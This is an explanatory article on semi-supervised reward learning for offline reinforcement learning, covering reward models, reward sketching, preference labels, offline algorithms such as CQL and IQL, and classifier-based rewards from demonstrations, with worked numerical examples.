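# Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning

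## Training from logged data that has no rewards

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns how to act from a numerical reward that scores what happens. Offline RL does this using only a fixed dataset of logged states and actions, but most recordings come without rewards. In semi-supervised reward learning, people judge a small part of the recordings, a model trained on those judgements scores the rest, and offline RL uses the scores in place of real rewards.

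*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) describes a DeepMind project that kept everything its robot arms recorded, whether they were controlled by a person, a script producing random motion or an earlier learned policy. One of its datasets holds about 37,900 episodes, each a single attempt of at most 20 seconds, or 193 hours in all. If someone now wants an arm to push the blue object into a corner of its basket, the recordings contain plenty of relevant motion but no rewards marking success at this task. Watching every episode at normal speed would take one person nearly five working weeks for each new task, whereas labelling a few dozen episodes takes an afternoon.

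### States, rewards and critics

RL models a task as a Markov decision process. At each timestep the environment is in a state $s$ (for the arm, camera images and joint positions), the learner takes an action $a$ (a motor command), and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function assigns a number $r(s,a)$ to each step. In many robot experiments it is 1 when the task is solved and 0 otherwise. Semi-supervised reward learning assumes the learner cannot see the ground-truth reward, which is the one the designers intend. Experimenters use it to score the final policy and, in simulated studies, also to simulate human labels and to train a separate policy for comparison.

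A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns a state into probabilities over actions. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives the standard formulation, in which the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a success 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

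Many algorithms get there through a critic, a learned estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and obeying the policy afterwards. Training pushes the critic towards a consistency condition,

$$Q(s,a) \approx r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action the policy would take in the next state. Two things about this equation matter later. The reward enters only through $r(s,a)$, so a dataset without rewards gives the critic nothing to learn from. And the critic's own estimate sits inside its training target, so an error at one state spreads to the states that lead there.

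### Why offline learners are pessimistic

An agent that learns online can correct such errors by acting. If the critic overrates swinging the gripper sideways, the policy tries it, gets no reward, and the next update lowers the estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that offline RL has no such check. If the data contain no sideways swing in that state, the network can only extrapolate the swing's value. Some extrapolated values will be too high and some too low, and a policy trained to choose the highest value will tend to choose actions that are overrated.

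Forbidding every departure from the data would solve this problem, but a policy can only improve on the recorded behaviour by doing something different. For this reason, Levine and colleagues describe offline RL as answering "what if" questions. The usual compromise is pessimism, which means assigning low values to actions that the data covers poorly. Some algorithms build pessimism into the critic, while others get a similar effect by keeping the policy near the recorded actions. With either approach, the learner may pass over a good action because it is rare in the dataset.

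Three algorithms recur in the research on learned rewards.

- Critic-regularised regression (CRR), which Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Critic Regularized Regression*, trains the policy to copy recorded actions selectively. In its simplest form it copies an action only if the critic values it above the action the current policy would take; a softer version gives better actions exponentially larger weights.
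- Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a term to the critic's training that pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and pushes up the values of recorded ones. If that term has enough weight, the value the critic assigns to the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates the critic at an action outside the dataset. It estimates the worth of a state by expectile regression, a squared-error fit that penalises underestimates more than overestimates and so leans towards the better recorded actions. The policy then copies recorded actions, with more weight on those the critic rates above that estimate.

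The setting $\tau$ controls how far IQL leans toward the best recorded actions. At 0.5 the fit gives the average value of the recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best recorded actions and fitting noise in a finite sample. At 0.7, the loss weights an underestimate 7/3 as heavily as an overestimate of the same size.

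All three algorithms take the rewards in the dataset as given. Their pessimism is aimed at errors about actions, though it also gives some protection against wrong rewards. Neither pessimism nor better labels can make up for poor coverage, where the dataset lacks much of what a good policy would visit. Levine and colleagues warn that if no recorded episode comes near success, the learner may have no way to discover it.

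### The three-step pipeline

Cabi and colleagues filled the missing rewards with a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward of a state, or of a state and action. Two DeepMind papers of the following year, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, and Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, set the procedure out in three steps:

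1. Fit a reward model $R$ on the scarce labels. These may be timestep labels, which are human judgements of the reward at single moments, or demonstrations, which are episodes recorded to show the task being done.
2. Run the model over the whole logged dataset and store a predicted reward $\hat r_t = R(s_t)$ at every timestep.
3. Train a policy with an offline RL algorithm, using $\hat r_t$ wherever the algorithm calls for a reward.

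Human effort goes into the first step, so it does not grow with the dataset. The same recordings can also be reused for new tasks, each of which needs only a new reward model and perhaps some new demonstrations. Cabi and colleagues drew three quarters of each training batch from all the recordings and one quarter from data specific to the target task. They found that the data from other tasks was important.

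A reward model can fail in this pipeline by memorising its training data. With a few demonstrations and a large network, it can score every demonstration state as 1 and everything else as 0, which gives the critic no information beyond the labels. Żołna and colleagues therefore randomly altered the training images and fitted the reward model on only half of the unlabelled data (logged episodes of mixed and unknown quality with no reward information). They then trained the policy and critic on all of it, so that many of the predicted rewards were for episodes the reward model had not been trained on.

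Errors in the reward model can also go unnoticed through all three steps and show up only when the policy runs. Cabi and colleagues, whose annotators drew reward curves over video, saw this on their robot. Early policies often exploited "delusions", the team's term for undesired behaviour to which the reward model gave high reward. Annotators labelled some of these episodes and the team restarted training, typically two or three times per task. Although the third step was offline, the project as a whole was not, because the team had to run the policy on the robot to find delusions. Where running a half-trained policy would be unsafe, as in treating patients, the first reward model may have to be good enough.

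### The baseline to beat

Behavioural cloning learns from demonstrations without rewards, a reward model or a critic. It uses supervised learning to train a network to output the action that the demonstrator took in each state, which amounts to CRR with every weight set to 1. Because it uses the same demonstrations as the reward-learning methods, its score is a baseline for judging whether their reward models and critics improve performance. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2020 that, on several datasets recorded from people, CQL was the only offline RL method they tested that outperformed behavioural cloning.

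The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is that mistakes compound. A cloned policy occasionally errs, and an error can take it to a state that no demonstrator visited. Its training gives no guidance there, so more errors follow. Levine and colleagues state that if the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could run its policy and ask an expert for the right action in the states it reached, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. For a 400-step episode and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 160 and 0.4. The larger figure is a worst case, but it explains why cloning needs many demonstrations covering many situations, which a person with little time cannot provide.

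Cloning the unlabelled episodes as well as the demonstrations shows the policy more situations but also worse examples. Żołna and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated Jaco arm, with about 8,000 episodes per task and a reward of 1 for each timestep at which the task is solved. On a sliding task, cloning only the 189 demonstrations gave an average return of 181, while cloning everything gave 103. On a task of stacking a toy banana, cloning only the 298 demonstrations gave 129, while cloning everything gave 210. Which version works better depends on the quality of the unlabelled data, which the experimenter does not know. CRR with a learned reward beat both versions on both tasks, with returns of 214 on sliding and 257 on stacking, while CRR with the ground-truth reward reached 312 and 300. Konyushkova and colleagues, using the same four arm tasks, found that cloning the demonstrations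 gave between one third and two thirds of the ground-truth score.

These experiments simulated the human labelling. The researchers used the simulator's hidden reward to pick demonstrations from the successful episodes, so they never mistook a failure for a success. A person labelling real video would sometimes make that mistake.

The pipeline uses the unlabelled episodes twice, and both uses contribute to the gain over cloning. One use is to train the reward model, where they provide contrast with the demonstrations. A model trained only on demonstrations gets only examples of the arm approaching the object competently, but then has to score thousands of episodes in which the arm misses, drops things or does a different job. Unlabelled episodes add such states to the training data, although labelling them is hard because some of the episodes are successes.

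The policy and critic can learn the effects of actions from the unlabelled episodes. A failed attempt at stacking may still contain a clean grasp. If one episode begins well and ends badly, and another passes through the same middle state and ends well, a critic can connect the good beginning to the good ending, even though no single episode contains both. Kostrikov and colleagues call this stitching, and it is the main thing offline RL can do that cloning cannot. In an insertion task, Żołna and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at 189 and varied only the number of unlabelled episodes. Returns rose with more unlabelled episodes and eventually reached the level of the demonstrations.

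### Where the idea came from

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the name "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" in an informal 2016 essay of that title. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda published a few months later by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, including Christiano, took it up as an approach to what they called scalable oversight. In semi-supervised RL the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes, but its score still depends on all of them. The motive then was more to reduce the need for human judgement than to reuse old recordings. For an office-cleaning robot, for example, the right measure might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but no user can do that for every training episode.

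The agenda's baseline is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run ordinary RL on the rest. The first improvement it lists is to train a model that predicts reward from the state and use it to estimate the reward of unlabelled episodes, which is the core of the pipeline above. The term "scalable oversight" has since taken on a narrower meaning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes it as the supervision of models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. The cleaning robot's owner, by contrast, is able to judge the office but lacks the time.

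*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first working algorithm. It divided a task into labelled settings, where the agent could observe its reward, and unlabelled settings, where it could not. For instance, a simulated cheetah-like robot received rewards for jumping a 0.2-metre wall, then practised on a 0.5-metre wall without rewards. The algorithm used the agent's successful behaviour in the labelled setting as demonstrations, and inferred a reward from these demonstrations and the agent's unrewarded experience.

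Across a range of wall heights, this succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the policy trained only with rewards and 73% when using a reward model fitted to the labelled settings alone. But on a task of steering around an obstacle, the same kind of reward model lowered the success rate from 65% to 29%, while the full algorithm raised it to 79%. The evidence is thin, with only four simulated tasks, but it is an early sign that a reward model fitted without the unlabelled data can make the policy worse.

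Finn and colleagues' agent kept acting in the unlabelled settings, so their method was not offline RL. Christiano, Leike and colleagues also trained agents online in the later and better-known *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which used human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions in Atari games and simulated locomotion. Offline methods cannot gather new experience where the reward model is uncertain.

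### Missing rewards and missing actions

"Semi-supervised offline RL" can also refer to a different problem, in which the unlabelled data lacks actions instead of rewards. *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2022) starts from data in which every episode has rewards but most lack actions, as a video of an expert would. As with missing rewards, the method trains a model on the complete episodes, uses it to fill in the missing actions, and runs offline RL on everything. The model is an inverse dynamics model, which predicts an action from the states before and after it. On several simulated locomotion benchmarks, some algorithms given actions for only 10% of the episodes matched versions given actions for all of them.

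Inferring a missing reward is harder than inferring a missing action. Two successive states often nearly determine the action that led from one to the other, because physics connects them. No amount of recorded motion determines which outcome the designers wanted, so that information has to come from the labels or from an assumption about the unlabelled episodes.

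## What human labels tell a reward model

People can supply that information in several forms, which differ in how much they specify about the reward and how long they take to give. Suppose a robot arm has 16 seconds to stack a green block on a red one, and an annotator checks the recording at two-second intervals. The annotator could mark each moment as solved or unsolved, which gives binary timestep labels, or score the progress so far numerically, which gives a continuous curve.

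| Moment | What the camera shows | Binary label | Progress curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gripper open, far from the blocks | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Gripper around the green block | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Green block in the air | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | Green block back in the basket after a slip | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Green block in the air again | 0 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Green block just above the red one | 0 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Green block on the red one, gripper still closed | 1 | 0.90 |
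| 8 | Green block on the red one, gripper clear | 1 | 0.95 |

The other three forms attach to longer stretches of video:

- An episode label for this recording is the single word "success".
- A demonstration is the recording itself, motor commands included, kept as an example of how to do the task.
- A pairwise preference needs two clips. Offered moments 2 to 4 and moments 4 to 6, the annotator would pick the second clip, in which the arm recovers the block instead of losing it.

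The binary labels mark exactly when the success occurs, but they give the same 0 to the dropped block at moment 4 and the nearly finished stack at moment 6. The curve gives these two moments different values. The episode label implies only that at least one moment was a success. In the simulated arm tasks of Konyushkova and colleagues, an episode could last 400 timesteps and ended 20 after the arm solved the task, so a reward model given only the label "success" has to identify about 20 successful timesteps among as many as 400.

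Konyushkova and colleagues describe timestep labels as laborious to produce and episode labels as usually easier to get. In their experiments, they gave the methods that use timestep labels 16 to 47 labelled episodes per task, and the methods that use episode labels 181 to 371. But both kinds of label came from the simulator's hidden reward, so the researchers set this ratio themselves, and it doesn't measure how long annotators would take.

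A demonstration can carry more information than an episode label. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set: a rating is one number from a range, a comparison is one of two trajectories, and a demonstration is one trajectory out of all possible ones. Choosing one trajectory from so many rules out a great many rewards, provided the person can make the robot do what they want, but often they can't. Cabi and colleagues noticed that around 15% of the human demonstrations in their dataset had failed at the task by the end of the episode. At that rate, treating 200 demonstrations as successes would produce about 30 wrong labels.

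### Reward sketching

Cabi and colleagues collected progress curves for a real robot through an interface they called reward sketching. The annotator moves a cursor along the episode's timeline, sees the video frame at that point, and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show progress on the task. For frames that show the finished task, the annotator draws the curve inside a green band at the top of the plot. One person can label hundreds of frames per minute by sweeping back and forth through the video instead of stopping at each frame.

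A full episode on this robot has 200 frames, so a sketch takes roughly a minute or less. The team gathered 894 sketched episodes for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. These counts are equal to 1.6% to 3.2% of the episodes in the datasets used for those tasks. At one episode a minute, the sketches for lifting the green block would take about 15 hours.

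The annotators largely agreed about which of two moments in an episode was better, but were often inconsistent in the overall scale of their curves. One person might put a lifted block at 0.45 and another at 0.25. A model that tried to reproduce the drawn values would have contradictory targets, so Cabi and colleagues trained theirs mainly to reproduce the order. For two frames $x_t$ and $x_q$ of the same episode, with sketched values $s$ and predicted rewards $r_\psi$, the ranking loss is

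$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r_\psi(x_t) - r_\psi(x_q) + \mu_r\} \quad \text{if } s(x_q) - s(x_t) > \mu_s,$$

and zero otherwise. A second loss deals with success:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; \tau_{r1} - r_\psi(x)\} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau_s \\ \max\{0,\; r_\psi(x) - \tau_{r2}\} & \text{if } s(x) < \tau_s \end{cases}$$

The ranking loss and the success loss are both hinge losses. Each is zero once a condition holds by some margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}$, with $\lambda = 10$. If the annotator drew one frame more than 0.2 above another (the threshold $\mu_s$), the model should score it at least 0.1 higher (the margin $\mu_r$). Frames count as successes if their sketched value is above 0.85 ($\tau_s$). The model should score these at least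 0.9 ($\tau_{r1}$) and frames below 0.85 at most 0.7 ($\tau_{r2}$).

For example, $x_t$ could be moment 4 of the imagined episode (the dropped block, sketched at 0.20) and $x_q$ could be moment 6 (the block above its target, sketched at 0.70). The sketched difference is 0.50, which exceeds 0.2, so the ranking loss applies. If the model predicts 0.55 for $x_t$ and 0.60 for $x_q$, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is $0.55 - 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.05$. Neither frame adds a success loss, since both predictions are below 0.7. Moment 7, sketched at 0.90, is a success. If the model scores it at 0.75, the success loss is 0.15. Multiplied by its weight of 10, this becomes 1.5, thirty times the ranking loss.

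The paper's text describes $x_t$ as the better of the two frames, but its formula treats $x_q$ as the better one. The formula is correct with $x_q$ as the better frame. If someone coding this follows the text and puts moment 6 in the place of $x_t$, the sketched difference becomes −0.50 and the pair has no effect on training.

The thresholds only partly solve the problem of scale. Suppose a more timid annotator draws the curve at 0.25 for the lifted block at moment 3 and at 0.10 for the dropped block. That difference of 0.15 is too small to count, while the first annotator's difference of 0.25 is large enough. The timid annotator therefore contributes fewer comparisons, but none that contradict the bolder one's. The ranking loss also never compares frames from different episodes. Only the success loss ties episodes to a common scale, and the green band gives annotators a shared mark for it.

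### Results on the robot

The team had recorded over 400 hours, including the 193 hours with coloured rigid objects and a 191-hour dataset of the arm handling a soft ball, a rope and a cloth. Much of the material has little to do with any particular task. In 71 hours of the rigid-object data, for example, a script moves the gripper to random places and opens and closes it at random times. Only about 600 full episodes of human control belong to the lifting and stacking tasks.

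The researchers ran each lifting and stacking policy from 10 starting positions in each of three conditions: familiar blocks, a harder mix of objects and positions, and green objects that were not in the training data. A human operator judged whether each attempt succeeded. They also retrained the policies with the reward model fixed, changing either the data or the type of critic.

| Policy training | Lifting: familiar / hard / unseen | Stacking: familiar / hard / unseen |
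|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Without the random motion | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only recordings of the target task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| All recordings, simpler critic | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

Each condition had 10 attempts, so a gap of 10 percentage points is a difference of one success, and the fall from 50% to 20% on unseen objects is a fall from five successes to two. The random motion plausibly helps, but the evidence is uncertain. The benefit of other tasks' recordings is much clearer. Across both tasks, policies with all the recordings succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts, while policies with only the target task's recordings succeeded in one. On the cloth task, with random starting conditions, the policy succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts.

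The main system used a distributional critic, which predicted the whole spread of possible returns instead of their average. It had none of the corrections for offline training that later methods rely on. Cabi and colleagues suggest that a standard algorithm worked without them partly because their data was diverse.

These results show that rewards learned from sketches can support useful policies on a physical robot. The team didn't train policies on binary labels, episode labels or preferences for comparison, so we can't conclude that sketches are better than other labels.

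### Reward delusions and the meaning of "offline"

Delusions appeared in early rounds, when policies found undesired behaviour with high predicted reward, because the reward model had been trained on few examples of failure. In the first round, annotators sketched randomly sampled demonstrations, most of which succeed. The model's predictions were therefore unreliable on the unfamiliar states that a half-trained robot reaches when it fails, and the policy exploited the overestimates as it would exploit a critic's. Sketching the policy's own episodes adds labels for those states, and two or three rounds were usually enough.

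Stacking improved over three successive policies. The first, which had about 82% of the data the team eventually collected, picked up the green block and dropped it. The second, with 94%, tried to stack it, and the third, with all of the data, succeeded. Each round brought more recordings as well as better rewards, so it's unclear from this sequence how much of the gain came from correcting the reward model.

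The team needed the robot to choose between policies as well as to find delusions. They trained several policies in parallel offline, each for 400,000 updates, and then tried the most promising on the robot.

A team with a truly fixed dataset could still remove some delusions by reviewing the logged episodes with the highest predicted rewards and relabeling any whose predicted reward is too high. But it couldn't find delusions about states that appear in no recording, so for those it would have to rely on pessimism.

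Correcting the reward during training can work quickly when the robot is available throughout. Cabi and colleagues tried this on inserting a USB key into a computer port. They started with 100 sketched demonstrations and trained the policy from scratch on the robot, while an annotator added about 65 more sketches. Over three runs, the average success rate passed 80% within eight hours. This was online RL, so it is evidence that sketches can provide rewards, but not that a policy can learn from old recordings.

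### When progress is hard to draw

Sketching works only for tasks in which a person can reliably tell which of two moments is further along. Cabi and colleagues say it doesn't suit tasks with cycles, such as walking, or tasks in which variable speed is important. A walking robot passes through the same posture on every stride, so a later frame is no closer to completion than an earlier one. A single frame also doesn't show how fast the robot is moving.

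Long tasks pose a different problem because people find it hard to put a number on progress. Using elapsed time as the progress label requires no annotator, but Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, a reward-modelling method for long robot tasks, explain why this fails for folding T-shirts. Flattening the shirt takes much longer in some recordings than in others, so a fully flattened shirt can get a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

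Chen and colleagues instead had annotators mark where each subtask begins and ends. Each subtask then gets a share of the progress scale equal to its average share of the episode's length, and progress rises evenly within it. If the earlier subtasks usually take 40% of the time and the current one takes 30%, a frame halfway through the current one gets $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. This makes values comparable between recordings, but a curve that rises evenly can't represent a setback such as a dropped object. They left recordings with serious mistakes out of training.

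The labels for *Grana*, an NVIDIA reward model (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), include the robot's mistakes. Annotators mark subtask boundaries and the intervals in which the robot performs poorly or loses progress, and a fixed rule turns these marks into a progress curve. For example, when the robot is halfway through the seventh of nine steps in assembling a model aeroplane, progress is 6.5/9. If it then drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9, which preserves the credit for the six finished steps.

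They also timed twelve annotators using the different methods on 100 recordings, and two reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the instructions. Giving progress scores directly took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and 76% of the annotations passed without revision. Marking only subtask boundaries took 1.1 minutes, with 96% passing, and marking both boundaries and poor execution took 1.5 minutes, with 90% passing. At the ten frames per second of Cabi and colleagues' robot, direct scoring would cover about 230 frames per minute of annotation time, which is consistent with the earlier claim of hundreds.

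The acceptance rates measure whether people followed a protocol, not whether their labels are right. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Cao and colleagues trained an existing reward model, RoboMeter, on the constructed curves instead of its original targets. They then tested how often it scored a well-executed moment above a poorly executed one from the same subtask in another episode. Accuracy rose from 64% to 84% on the aeroplane and from 76% to 87% on a model car.

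*Event2Reward* (2026) goes further in avoiding numerical labels. Its annotators mark events such as a stall, or a setback followed by recovery, and the method converts these into statements that one moment is ahead of another. The reward model has to find scores that fit those statements, much as it did with sketches. Part of the labelling can now be automated. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and independent human annotators chose the same main category for 87.56% of 8,146 robot recordings. This level of agreement makes machine labels useful, but the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that supervision from a model inherits that model's biases and errors.

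### Preferences between clips

Preferences need no progress scale at all. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show a person two clips from a logged dataset and ask which is better. To turn the answers into rewards they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers clip $\tau_j$ to clip $\tau_i$ is

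$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}.$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the reward model gave the imagined episode the values on the progress curve, the rewards for moments 2 to 4 would sum to 0.85 and those for moments 4 to 6 to 1.35, and the model would predict a 62% chance that the annotator prefers the second clip. This prediction depends only on the difference between the sums, so adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change it when the clips are equally long. Preferences between such clips therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward.

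A preference also doesn't show which moment decided it. One answer constrains only the total rewards of two clips, whereas a sketch of 200 frames contains 19,900 pairs of frames, though many differ by too little to count. But preferences can compare clips from different episodes, and they suit behaviour with no end point. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated point robot whose recordings contained only trips between random places, with no complete circuit of its maze. From preferences for anticlockwise motion, it learned to circle the maze indefinitely. An algorithm selected pairs of clips that were likely to be informative, rather than choosing them at random.

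In theory, comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations can. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. A demonstration implies only that one trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting state, while comparisons can rank any two trajectories. But the proof is about everything that comparisons could reveal, so it doesn't imply that ten comparisons give more information about the reward than ten demonstrations.

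### Time, effort and disagreement

Shin and colleagues assume that preferences are much easier to give than detailed reward values or near-optimal demonstrations. Recent measurements support this for physical effort, but the evidence on time is more mixed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared questionnaire ratings of physical demand from two groups of 12 people. The average was 3.8 among those who answered preference queries and 31.7 among those who corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. The groups came from separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

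*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of labelling times, using a simulated car-racing game. A timestep label (good, unsafe or neutral) took 1.66 seconds on average, and a preference between two clips took 7.09 seconds. The best model needed 2,205 timestep labels or 500 preferences, so the total times were nearly equal, at 61 and 59 minutes. After only 20 minutes of labelling, however, cars trained on preferences drove considerably better than cars trained on timestep labels from the same 20 minutes. Part of the time for each preference is spent watching the clips, and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that the time per label falls when annotators judge one pair of videos on several criteria.

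To measure disagreement in the racing experiments, a second person answered the same 600 queries. Both annotators skipped 172, often because the clips were ambiguous or unrealistic. Where both answered and at least one clip showed unsafe driving, they disagreed on 6 of 293 queries, or 2%. Where both cars stayed safely on the road, they disagreed on 22 of 97, or 23%. This roughly matches the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that choices are close to even when two clips are about equally good. Errors on the clear cases did more harm. When the researchers deliberately corrupted more than 15% of the answers about unsafe driving, every method they tested failed.

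With help, crowd workers can reach high agreement with experts. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 people with no background in RL or robotics to compare clips from logged datasets. On a simulated left turn in traffic, worked examples and a filter that discarded inaccurate annotators raised agreement with expert answers to 98%. Policies trained with IQL on the crowd's preferences succeeded in 71% of attempts across three driving tasks, compared with 70% for policies trained on a hand-designed reward that combined eight factors. Yuan and colleagues also reported competitive scores on standard locomotion and maze benchmarks, but those scores are weaker evidence about the labels, because Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward does about as well on many such benchmarks.

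In other datasets, human preferences often conflict with benchmark rewards. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that human preferences contradicted the ground-truth reward 60% of the time in one dataset of a simulated hand manipulating a pen and 55% of the time in another. Random labels would contradict it about half the time. When they added artificial noise to preferences for a simulated four-legged robot, every preference-based method performed worse as the noise approached 50%.

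Some of these contradictions, which Yang and colleagues treat as noise, may be real differences of opinion. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot, each shown with its return above it. In some comparisons most of them still chose the clip with the lower return, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect to a viewer. If the designers would agree with the volunteers, the benchmark's reward is wrong. A policy trained on the volunteers' answers would still score poorly, because the experiments measure success with that same reward.

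## Treating unlabelled episodes as failures

A designer with a few demonstrations and no other labels can still assign every timestep a reward, using 1 for timesteps in demonstrations and 0 for those in unlabelled episodes. These flat labels require nothing beyond the demonstrations, but many are wrong, because some unlabelled episodes succeed and nearly every demonstration begins with the task unsolved.

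### Flat labels as rewards

Flat labels worked first for agents that learn online. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) stored demonstrations in the agent's memory with a reward of 1 and gave the agent's own actions a reward of 0. Each training batch was half demonstrations and half new experience. The critic counts future rewards, so actions that lead back to demonstrated states also get high values. This teaches the agent to recover after straying, which behavioural cloning doesn't. SQIL outperformed cloning on video games and simulated locomotion. It was competitive with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a more complicated online method that trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's and uses its output as the reward.

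The rule becomes inconsistent as the agent improves, because the same behaviour earns 1 in a demonstration and 0 when the agent produces it. The half-and-half batches limit the problem by keeping the average reward for that behaviour at 0.5, even if the agent's behaviour becomes indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. Reddy and colleagues found that the decay in reward did no harm if they stopped training once the critic's error had settled.

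Other online evidence is less favourable. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm on a lifting task with the same constant rewards. It scored about half as high as an arm trained with a learned reward. When they added two irrelevant blocks to the scene, the arm with constant rewards learned almost nothing.

Treating unlabelled episodes as failures makes the labels in a logged dataset inconsistent from the start, because some of those episodes are successes. On the simulated Jaco arm, Żołna and colleagues ran CRR with flat labels as the rewards. The return on the sliding task was 58, far below the 181 from cloning the demonstrations. On the task of stacking the toy banana, the return was 208, about the same as from cloning all the episodes.

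### Flat labels as targets for a classifier

Żołna and colleagues called their own method Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL). It trains a classifier on the flat labels and uses the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, as the reward. In its simplest version, the classifier $R$ minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1 - R(s))],$$

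where $\mathcal{D}_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathcal{D}_U$ the unlabelled data. The first term penalises low scores on demonstration states, and the second penalises high scores on unlabelled ones.

Suppose a state makes up a fraction $d_E$ of the demonstration timesteps and $d_U$ of the unlabelled ones. It contributes $-d_E \log R - d_U \log(1-R)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives $d_E/R = d_U/(1-R)$, so the best score is

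$$R^*(s) = \frac{d_E(s)}{d_E(s) + d_U(s)}.$$

The ideal classifier therefore measures how common a state is in the demonstrations relative to the unlabelled data. For example, suppose the arm spends the first half of every episode approaching an object. In the second half, the task is solved in all the demonstrations and in a quarter of the unlabelled episodes. In the other unlabelled episodes, the arm spends the second half in states that no demonstration contains.

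| Kind of state | Share of demonstration timesteps | Share of unlabelled timesteps | Ground-truth reward | Classifier's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Solved | 50% | 12.5% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Failing | 0% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |

The errors in the last column come from two kinds of wrong label. False negatives are unlabelled timesteps that show success but get a 0, and they lower the score for solved states from 1 to 0.8. False positives are demonstration timesteps that get a 1 before the task is solved, and they raise the score for approaching from 0 to 0.5. The three states are still ranked sensibly, but solving the task now raises the reward by 0.3 instead of 1.

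This calculation assumes that the same states appear in both datasets. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a network that memorises them reproduces the flat labels, including their errors.

ORIL limits memorisation in general by altering the images and splitting the unlabelled data. It randomly changes the images' brightness, contrast and colour saturation, crops and rotates them, and adds noise, which makes individual frames harder to recognise. The split helps with false negatives in particular. If a successful episode is in the half not used to train the reward model, the model cannot have memorised a 0 for it and can score it by its resemblance to the demonstrations.

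### Correcting for hidden successes

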